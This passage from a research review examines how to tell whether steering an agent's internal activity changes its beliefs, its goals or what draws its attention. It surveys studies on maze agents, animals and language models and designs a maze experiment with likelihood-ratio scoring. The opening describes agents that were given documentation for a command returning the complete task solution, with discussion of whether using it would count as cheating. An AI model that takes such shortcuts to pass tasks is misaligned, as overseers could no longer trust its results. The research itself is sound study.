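An agent may also take in a fact correctly and do nothing with it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the computer environments where language models worked. In one set of everyday tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%.

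This looks like walking past the cheese, and Engländer and colleagues attribute it to a lack of curiosity. But a model might also not use the command because it regards doing so as cheating. It would then have understood the evidence but prefer not to act on it, so the low rate alone doesn't show that the model failed to update.

The effect of reasoning fits the curiosity explanation better. On a set of command-line tasks, the same model used 18% of the solutions it found when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length. Giving models a dedicated editing tool on a set of programming tasks made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Both changes altered how the models responded to what they saw, even though their tasks stayed the same.

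### Acting against a correct belief

Correcting the belief helped in the cases that Wang and colleagues studied, but Okcu and colleagues found failures that a correct belief didn't prevent. Their agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. The reports were answers to separate questions, so the model may not have used the information when it chose its move.

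To measure such failures, Okcu and colleagues define a *belief-action gap*. They estimate how likely the agent thinks each possible state is and how much it values each state it could reach next. The gap is

*R* = (expected value of the best single move) − (expected value of the move it made),

with both expectations taken over the agent's own estimated beliefs. In an example they constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48, even if its beliefs are wrong. If it knew its true state before choosing, it could expect 5.34, so uncertainty costs it another 1.39.

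In 3,194 real decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model answered at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The beliefs that the researchers could decode became less precise after reasoning, so more precise beliefs about the grid don't explain the improvement. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers inferred the agent's values from its moves. Their value model predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from misjudging the agent's values.

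Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask which move it favoured and what it believed about its surroundings. The favoured move changed 682 times, but a reported belief became correct or incorrect in only 14 of those cases. As the Sokoban network also suggests, a steered agent that turns round when it sees the real target hasn't necessarily corrected a false belief.

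### Believed goals and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a more direct attempt to find where an agent believes its goal is. The researchers trained a small network to predict what was on each square of the grid from gpt-oss-20b's activity. The square to which the network gave the highest probability of being the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the real goal, even on 15 × 15 grids.

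On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Many of its errors might therefore come from a false belief rather than a different goal.

This figure probably overstates the role of false beliefs. An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open grids, where several moves are often equally good. The share was 88% on fairly open grids and 37% in the densest mazes. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the decoded map, which would be surprising if the map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs.

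A useless key could distract the same agent without any edit. When the researchers put a key on grids that had no door, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. On other grids, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the agent collected it 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key.

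The researchers suggest that the agent associates keys with progress in games. That association could make it expect the key to be useful, make it want the key, or draw its attention to the key. Any of these would pull the agent off course. If an edit steers an agent towards an object it already favours, such as a key or door, the experimenter needs to know how strongly that object attracts the agent without the edit.

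The researchers first tried a version of the task in which fog hid most of the grid, which would have suited the visible-target test. They dropped it because gpt-oss-20b kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, even with a full record of its actions. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, did the same. An empty-arrival test can't give a clear result for an agent that returns to dead ends it has already visited.

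### States that researchers can read but not set

An edit that fails to change an agent's course is also hard to interpret. The grid-world researchers tried to change gpt-oss-20b's move by copying in activity from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts, although the researchers could read the goal's approximate location from single layers. Copying every layer at once did change the move, provided they did it for the words describing the grid or just before the answer. But replacing all the activity for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so the result is weak evidence of where the model keeps its belief.

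Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble steering the model's reasoning. They could use its activity just before an answer to predict fairly well how settled it was on a move. But when they added a vector associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size. Copying in all the activity from the last 12 tokens of another piece of reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Adding a single sentence claiming that another move was correct usually made the model switch, even when it had strongly favoured its original choice.

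The vector's failure doesn't show that the model had a fixed goal or ignored the activity the researchers had edited. They had decoded how settled the model was, but the edit was meant to change which move it chose. They also had no vector known to work on this model, so they couldn't tell whether the model's state resisted steering or the edit was poor.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) handles this problem by checking the steering method before using it to test whether a model had settled on an answer. The researchers tried to change the answer at the point where the model gave it. This failed in all 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion about the decision. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features that best match a probe for truth need not be the ones that drive a model's behaviour, so a probe that reads the right information may not lead to a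 working edit.

### Steering that changes searching and stopping

An edit can change an agent's course without changing its goal or its belief about the target. Makowski and colleagues used a vector to prompt reasoning in robots that had gone wrong. The vector contained no information about the route, yet 59% of the failed runs recovered. Some might have recovered without it if the researchers had let them continue. But if the vector caused the recoveries, an edit that made an agent reason *less* could leave it walking to the wrong place with its goal unchanged.

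The same study is a reason to check what kind of evidence an agent uses. When Makowski and colleagues replaced words in the instruction with their opposites, one model, NaVILA, changed its early moves but was much less affected later in the route. They conclude that its later moves depend mainly on what it sees. Another model, AwareVLN, keeps a summary of its progress as it reasons. They suggest that its belief that the task is complete may compete with the altered instruction near the end of a route, though they can't explain why it becomes unstable there. An agent like this might stop because it believes it has finished, regardless of where it is.

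Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, worked more directly on searching and stopping. They took failed attempts at household tasks and separated the steps that made progress from those that repeated a command or caused an error. They derived a steering vector from the difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of steps, and added it at every word the agent generated.

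To see what the vector did, they broke the model's activity into 16 features and had another language model label them. One feature, labelled as declaring the task complete too early, was active in 40% of steps in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. Another, labelled as searching cabinets systematically after finding one empty, was active in 39% of steps in failed runs and 60% in successful ones. In a task to find and heat an object, the steering strengthened the search feature and weakened the early-completion feature.

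This evidence concerns features in one task and doesn't measure how often the agent searched or stopped. However, the full method, which chooses between this kind of vector and one based on whole attempts, raised one model's success rate on the household tasks from 30.6% to 40.3%, so the steering affected more than the labels.

Zhao and colleagues built the vector from effective and ineffective steps, without giving the agent a new goal or destination. Yet the vector appears to affect the two behaviours used in the empty-arrival test to distinguish a belief from a goal. If an edit has a similar side effect, an agent sent to an empty place might search the surroundings because the edit makes searching more likely. If the edit has the opposite side effect, the agent might stop and announce that it had finished, although it had found nothing and still wanted the original target.

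## What the cases share and how a decisive test would be built

An agent may search too little or stop too early whatever its goal is. A steered agent's behavior is therefore hard to interpret until researchers know how the same agent behaves with an ordinary false belief and with a new goal. None of the studies covered so far made both comparisons.

| Agent | What researchers changed | How long the change lasted | Could contrary evidence reach the agent? | Had it learned what to do at an empty target? | What it did | Explanations that survive |
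|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent of Mini and colleagues | One activation that tracks cheese | Sustained | Cheese in view throughout, but no memory | No, episodes ended at the cheese | Often passed the cheese and went to the phantom | Belief or salience edit |
| DeepMind agent of Banino and colleagues | Stored code for the goal's location | Sustained | It found no reward, but this didn't correct the code | No, the goal never moved during an episode | Went to the phantom and circled | Belief edit (more plausible) or goal edit |
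| Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues | Planned route | Partly sustained | Whole board in view | Not relevant | Took a longer route to the real targets | Plan edit, perhaps with a false belief about a wall |
| Sokoban network in later studies | Planned route | Released | Whole board in view | Not relevant | Usually replaced a poor plan | Plan edit |
| Fly, goal signal | Direction it was trying to go | Sustained | No target to be wrong about | Not relevant | Held a new direction | Goal edit |
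| Fly, compass | Direction it registered as its heading | Released | No test with a returning landmark | Not relevant | Often turned to restore the old reading | Belief edit |
| Desert ant | Vision on the way home | Until its first turn | Yes, once its eyes were uncovered | Yes, ants search for a nest they have missed | Searched too early, then moved on | False belief |
| Mouse on a track | Place-cell activity | About a second per run | Yes, from pictures on the track | No | Licked too early or overran the reward | False belief about its position, or triggered licking |
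| Mouse after sleep | Link between a place and reward | Lasted after waking | Yes, the place held no reward | No | Went there, then seemed to lose interest | Belief, goal or salience edit |
| Language model, false facts | Weights | Permanent | Yes, in the conversation | Not relevant | Resisted arguments, often yielded to a full account | False belief or role-play |
| Language model, personas | Activity while answering | Sustained | Yes, from examples | Not relevant | Changed its answers after enough examples | Belief, goal or salience edit |
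| Language model, off-topic steering | Activity at every word | Sustained | Yes, from its own text | Not relevant | Sometimes restarted and answered the question | Salience edit or misread question |

The ant is the table's clearest case of a false belief, and the fly is its clearest case of an edited goal. Neither of the artificial agents that walked to an empty place had learned what to do there. A decisive test needs a single agent that can have either a false belief or a new goal and that behaves differently in the two cases.

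### The maze and the training

The multi-room mazes that Banino and colleagues used are a good starting point. Each episode had a new layout on an 11 × 11 grid, and the agent saw only what was in front of it. A red object marked the goal. In one version, doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so the agent had to cope with a changing maze, though the goal itself stayed put. Training for the new experiment would need five changes:

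1. **The target sometimes moves.** In perhaps a fifth of episodes, it moves while the agent can't see it, sometimes to the next room and sometimes across the maze. This teaches the agent that its memory can be wrong.
2. **The target is sometimes hidden.** Several rooms contain a box with a lid. In half the episodes the target is in one of the boxes, and in the other half it lies in the open.
3. **Collecting is a separate action with a small cost.** The agent also needs an action for standing still, which the DeepMind agent lacked.
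4. **Episodes continue after arrival,** whether or not the agent finds anything.
5. **The task varies.** An instruction at the start of each episode tells the agent either to collect the target or to go to a particular room and stay there. The instruction then disappears, so the agent has to remember it.

The test uses closed boxes because an agent that can see a square is empty has no reason to try to collect anything from it. If the agent tries to collect from a closed box, it must think something may be inside. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives an everyday parallel. Harold walks to the library on a Sunday, when it is closed. He may want a book and wrongly believe the library is open, or he may know it is closed and want to return a book through the night drop box. His walk is the same in both cases, but at the library he will either try the door or use the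 drop box.

Varying the task makes it possible to change the agent's goal with an edit that is then removed. An agent that has only ever had one goal may hold it in its fixed parameters. In that case, an edit to its activity could change the goal only temporarily, and the agent would go back to its old goal when the edit stopped, which would look like a corrected belief. If the agent has learned to keep its current task in memory, a single edit can change the task, and the change can last.

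The agent must also be able to correct the memory, which it could not do with DeepMind's stored code. A recurrent network that learns when to update its memory would be suitable.

The experiment is worth running only if, before any editing, the agent reliably goes to a target that comes into view, leaves an empty box to search elsewhere, and stays in a room when instructed to.

The researchers should also train many copies of the agent. Banino and colleagues trained 60 with different random starting points and training settings. A thousand runs of one network show how that network responds to the edit, but another network may store its target differently.

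### Making the edit and releasing it

Each run begins with the agent seeing the target in room A. The agent then walks to a junction from which it can see neither room A nor room B, which contains a closed, empty box. Here the experimenter makes the edit once, pointing the agent to room B, and makes no further changes. There are three kinds of run:

- For the visible-target test, the corridor to room B passes an open doorway through which the agent can see the target in room A.
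- For the empty-arrival test, the doorway is shut, and the agent reaches room B without seeing the target again.
- For a control, the agent walks for just as long but sees neither the target nor room B.

The control is needed because a released edit may fade by itself, and the agent could then turn aside in the visible-target test without having responded to the target.

The experimenter then repeats all three kinds of run with a sustained edit. If the agent turns aside after a released edit but walks on under a sustained one, it probably ignored the target under the sustained edit because that edit kept overriding what it saw. If the agent walks on in both cases, the experimenter uses the released edit for the comparison with an ordinary false belief and an ordinary change of goal.

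A random edit of the same size shows how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the network, but the test needs several such edits because their effects can vary widely. When Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent with vectors from five untrained probes, the average success rate for the agent's path was about 30%, and the standard deviation was at least as large as that average in two of the three layers and almost as large in the other. A researcher who tried only one of these vectors could have concluded that random edits do nothing or that they work nearly as well as the real edit.

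### Agents with a known false belief or a known new goal

The first reference group has a natural false belief. These agents see the target in room A, later see it in room B, and then walk to the junction. While they can see neither room, the experimenter moves the target back to room A. They see the target in room A first because the steered agents also saw it there. Without that step, a steered agent might return to room A only because it remembered the target there, a memory the reference agents would lack.

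This group is needed because the maze agents may show the belief inertia that Wang and colleagues found in language-model agents. If so, the maze agents could walk past the target even when they simply have a false belief.

The second reference group has a real change of goal. These agents see the target in room A, then receive a new instruction at the junction to go to room B and stay there. As a check, the researchers could retrain some copies of the agent to seek room B. Retraining may change other habits, including how thoroughly the agent searches, so the instruction gives a cleaner comparison. Both groups should also receive a random edit at the junction, so that any general disturbance affects them as it affects the steered agents.

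The three groups should set out for room B equally often. The experimenter can adjust the strength of the edit until, say, 90% of steered agents take the corridor to room B. She can bring the other two groups to the same rate by varying how long ago the false-belief agents saw the target in room B and how clearly the instruction appears to the changed-goal agents. She should make these adjustments in runs separate from the test, so that the test results don't influence the choice of strength. She should also match the groups for each layout, since Mini and colleagues found that the same kind of edit worked less well in larger mazes.

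Even so, agents that set out for room B equally often may not be equally confident. An agent may set out for it almost every time whether it gives the room a probability of 0.7 or 0.999, but it will need much more evidence to turn round in the second case. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at several strengths, including some at which agents set out only 60% or 75% of the time. If the steered agents resemble the false-belief group at one strength and the changed-goal group at another, the difference may be due to confidence.

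### What to record

The most useful measurements are:

- **Time at the empty spot**, separating standing still from moving around.
- **Attempts to collect**, including repeated attempts at the same box.
- **Spread of the search**, measured by how many different squares and boxes the agent checks in a fixed number of steps.
- **Next destination**, especially whether the agent goes to room A, to an unopened box or to nowhere in particular.
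- **Returns to room B**, and whether the agent has checked other places in between.
- **Change of course on sighting the target**, along with how far away the target was and how long it stayed in view.

A probe that reads the target's remembered location can add to these. The researchers could use it before the edit, after the edit and after the agent has seen the evidence, much as Wang and colleagues questioned their agents at three points. But a probe that reads the activity the edit changed will detect the phantom location whether or not the rest of the network uses that location. The probe should therefore read a later part of the network, and the researchers should train it on unedited runs.

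In some runs, the box should contain a different object that the agent has sometimes been told to collect. If the edit made the agent want that object instead of the target, the agent will collect it.

### Inferring belief and desire from a path that turns back

Baker and colleagues describe a psychology experiment on how people make this kind of inference. In it, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

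People who watched an animation of this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, though that truck never appeared. Walking past the Korean truck suggests he hoped for something better, and turning back suggests Lebanese food wasn't what he hoped for. Neither half of the path alone would support the conclusion.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference as

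Pr(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*).

Here *A* is the agent's action, *D* its desires, *P* what it perceives and *S* the situation. *B*₀ is its belief before looking, *B*₁ its belief afterwards, and *B* stands for both. The factors on the right-hand side describe, from left to right, how the agent acts on its beliefs and desires, how it updates its beliefs, what it can see from where it is, and what the observer assumed beforehand.

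A change in any of the first three factors could make an agent walk past its target. A goal edit changes *D*, a sustained belief edit fixes *B*₁ whatever the agent perceives, and damage to the agent's vision changes *P*. The formula has no term for attraction without desire, so an observer who applied it to a salience edit would probably conclude that the agent wanted to be in room B.

Across 73 versions of the food-truck scene, the model's estimates correlated with the average judgements of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model instead assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation was still 0.72 for desires but about zero for beliefs.

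The 2011 study also tested a model in which the student's beliefs never changed after he set out. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. This model could explain why the student turned back only if he started with implausible beliefs. Someone watching an agent under a sustained belief edit can make the opposite mistake. She assumes the agent can update its beliefs when it can't, so she has to attribute a strange desire to it to explain why it keeps walking.

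The experiments also suggest putting other objects in the boxes, because finding the wrong object in a box helps to show what the agent wanted. When the student found the far spot empty and turned back, this showed that he wanted something that wasn't there, but people could no longer tell whether he had hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food.

Baker and colleagues assume that desires stay the same throughout an episode, but a goal edit changes them partway through. To use the observer's model on steered agents, researchers would need to let it include a new desire at the moment of the edit. Otherwise, it would fit a single desire to the whole path.

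A more recent approach learns the inference from data. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. The pedestrians had preferences among 24 places of six kinds, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The network estimated each pedestrian's desires and beliefs separately, then predicted the destination from those estimates and the path so far.

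Doering and colleagues could therefore edit either estimate and see how the prediction changed. Halfway along a path, replacing the estimated desires with a preference for a single kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to that kind of place by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for pedestrians the network hadn't seen in training. The comparison somewhat favors the desire edit, which replaced the whole set of preferences, while the belief edit mainly changed one entry out of 24. But the network also predicted destinations almost as well when they removed beliefs from it.

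These edits changed an observer's estimate of a pedestrian's mind but did not change the pedestrian. To check the network's predictions, the researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited desire or belief and had it choose again. In the setting with many false beliefs, the network's top prediction for the destination matched the pedestrian's choice in 18% to 22% of cases after desire edits and 6% to 8% after belief edits.

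An observer like this will tend to attribute an odd path to an odd desire, which is the error the maze experiment has to avoid. It also can't yet interpret either test, because the pedestrians' beliefs stay fixed throughout each episode, so it has no examples of anyone turning back after learning something. Doering and colleagues leave belief changes within an episode to future work. Until that work is done, the reference groups are a safer guide, because they show directly how the same agent behaves when it is mistaken.

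### Scoring one agent

The *likelihood ratio* compares how often a behaviour occurs in the two reference groups:

LR = Pr(behaviour | false belief) / Pr(behaviour | changed goal).

A ratio above 1 favours a belief edit, and a ratio below 1 favours a goal edit. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 empty-arrival runs in each reference group, and the researchers record whether each agent tries to collect from the box and whether it leaves room B within 20 steps:

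| What the agent does in room B | False belief | Changed goal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to collect, then leaves | 72% | 6% | 12 |
| Tries to collect and stays | 18% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Leaves without trying | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Stays without trying | 2% | 66% | 0.03 |

If a steered agent tries the box and then leaves, the likelihood ratio is 12 in favor of a false belief over a changed goal. In the false-belief group, 90% of agents try the box, compared with 30% of the changed-goal group, a ratio of 3. The figures for leaving are 80% and 10%, a ratio of 8. Multiplying these two ratios would give 24, twice the correct value, because most of the agents that leave in the changed-goal group also tried the box, perhaps because they had missed the new instruction and were still looking for the target.

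Suppose that in the visible-target test, 60% of the false-belief group and 4% of the changed-goal group turn aside for the target, a ratio of 15. If the steered agent turns aside in one run and, in a separate run, tries the empty box and leaves, the combined ratio is 12 × 15 = 180. If a belief edit and a goal edit are the only possibilities and seemed equally likely beforehand, and the runs are independent, the odds are now 180 to 1 in favour of a belief edit.

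Runs of the same network usually aren't independent. In their test of false beliefs on familiar pedestrians, Doering and colleagues found a drop in the destination's predicted probability, with *p* = 0.0001 when they counted every episode separately but *p* = 0.052 when they counted each pedestrian once. In the maze experiment, the researchers should calculate the rates for each trained network and check whether the conclusion holds across networks.

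Small counts also make the ratio uncertain. The 2% in the last row is two runs out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, the ratio in favour of a goal edit would be about 9 to 1 instead of 33 to 1.

### A mixed result

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the steered agents behave like this after a released edit:

| Behaviour | False belief | Changed goal | Steered |
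|---|---|---|---|
| Turns aside for the visible target | 60% | 4% | 58% |
| Tries to collect in room B, then leaves | 72% | 6% | 8% |
| Tries to collect in room B and stays | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Leaves room B without trying | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Stays in room B without trying | 2% | 66% | 76% |

The agents turn aside for the target about as often as mistaken agents do, but once they reach room B they behave like agents that were told to go there. The most common result is turning aside in the first test and, in a separate run for the second, staying without trying the box. The likelihood ratio of a belief edit to a goal edit is 15 for the first result and 0.03 for the second. Together the results favour a goal edit by only 2.2 to 1, which looks like weak evidence for choosing between two reasonable explanations.

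Both explanations fit the steered agents poorly. That pair of results occurs in 44% of cases among the steered agents, but would occur in only 1.2% of cases in the false-belief group (0.60 × 0.02) and 2.6% in the changed-goal group (0.04 × 0.66). The likelihood ratio only compares the two groups with each other, so researchers should always check whether the steered agent resembles either of them.

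The edit can't simply have produced a false belief in some runs and a new goal in others. For the agents to turn aside 58% of the time, about 96% of them would need a false belief. Only about 4% would then stay in room B without trying the box, but 76% did.

A moderate pull towards one box produced the same pattern in the five-box example, so the steered agents may have a second, weaker goal of being in room B, or room B may merely attract them. An attraction that works only while the edit is active is unlikely, because the edit has ended and something in the agents' memory must be keeping them there.

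The edit may simply have made the agents worse at collecting or searching. To check this, the experimenter can make the same edit and then let the agent see someone put the target into the box in room B. If it still doesn't try the box, its behaviour in the empty room is little evidence of what it believed.

If the agent tries the box, the next step is to distinguish a weak goal from attraction by blocking the direct way to room B and leaving open a short detour that takes the agent out of sight of the room. A third reference group of unedited agents, with a bright but worthless object in room B, would also help. If the steered agents give up at the blocked corridor as often as these agents do, attraction becomes the better explanation.
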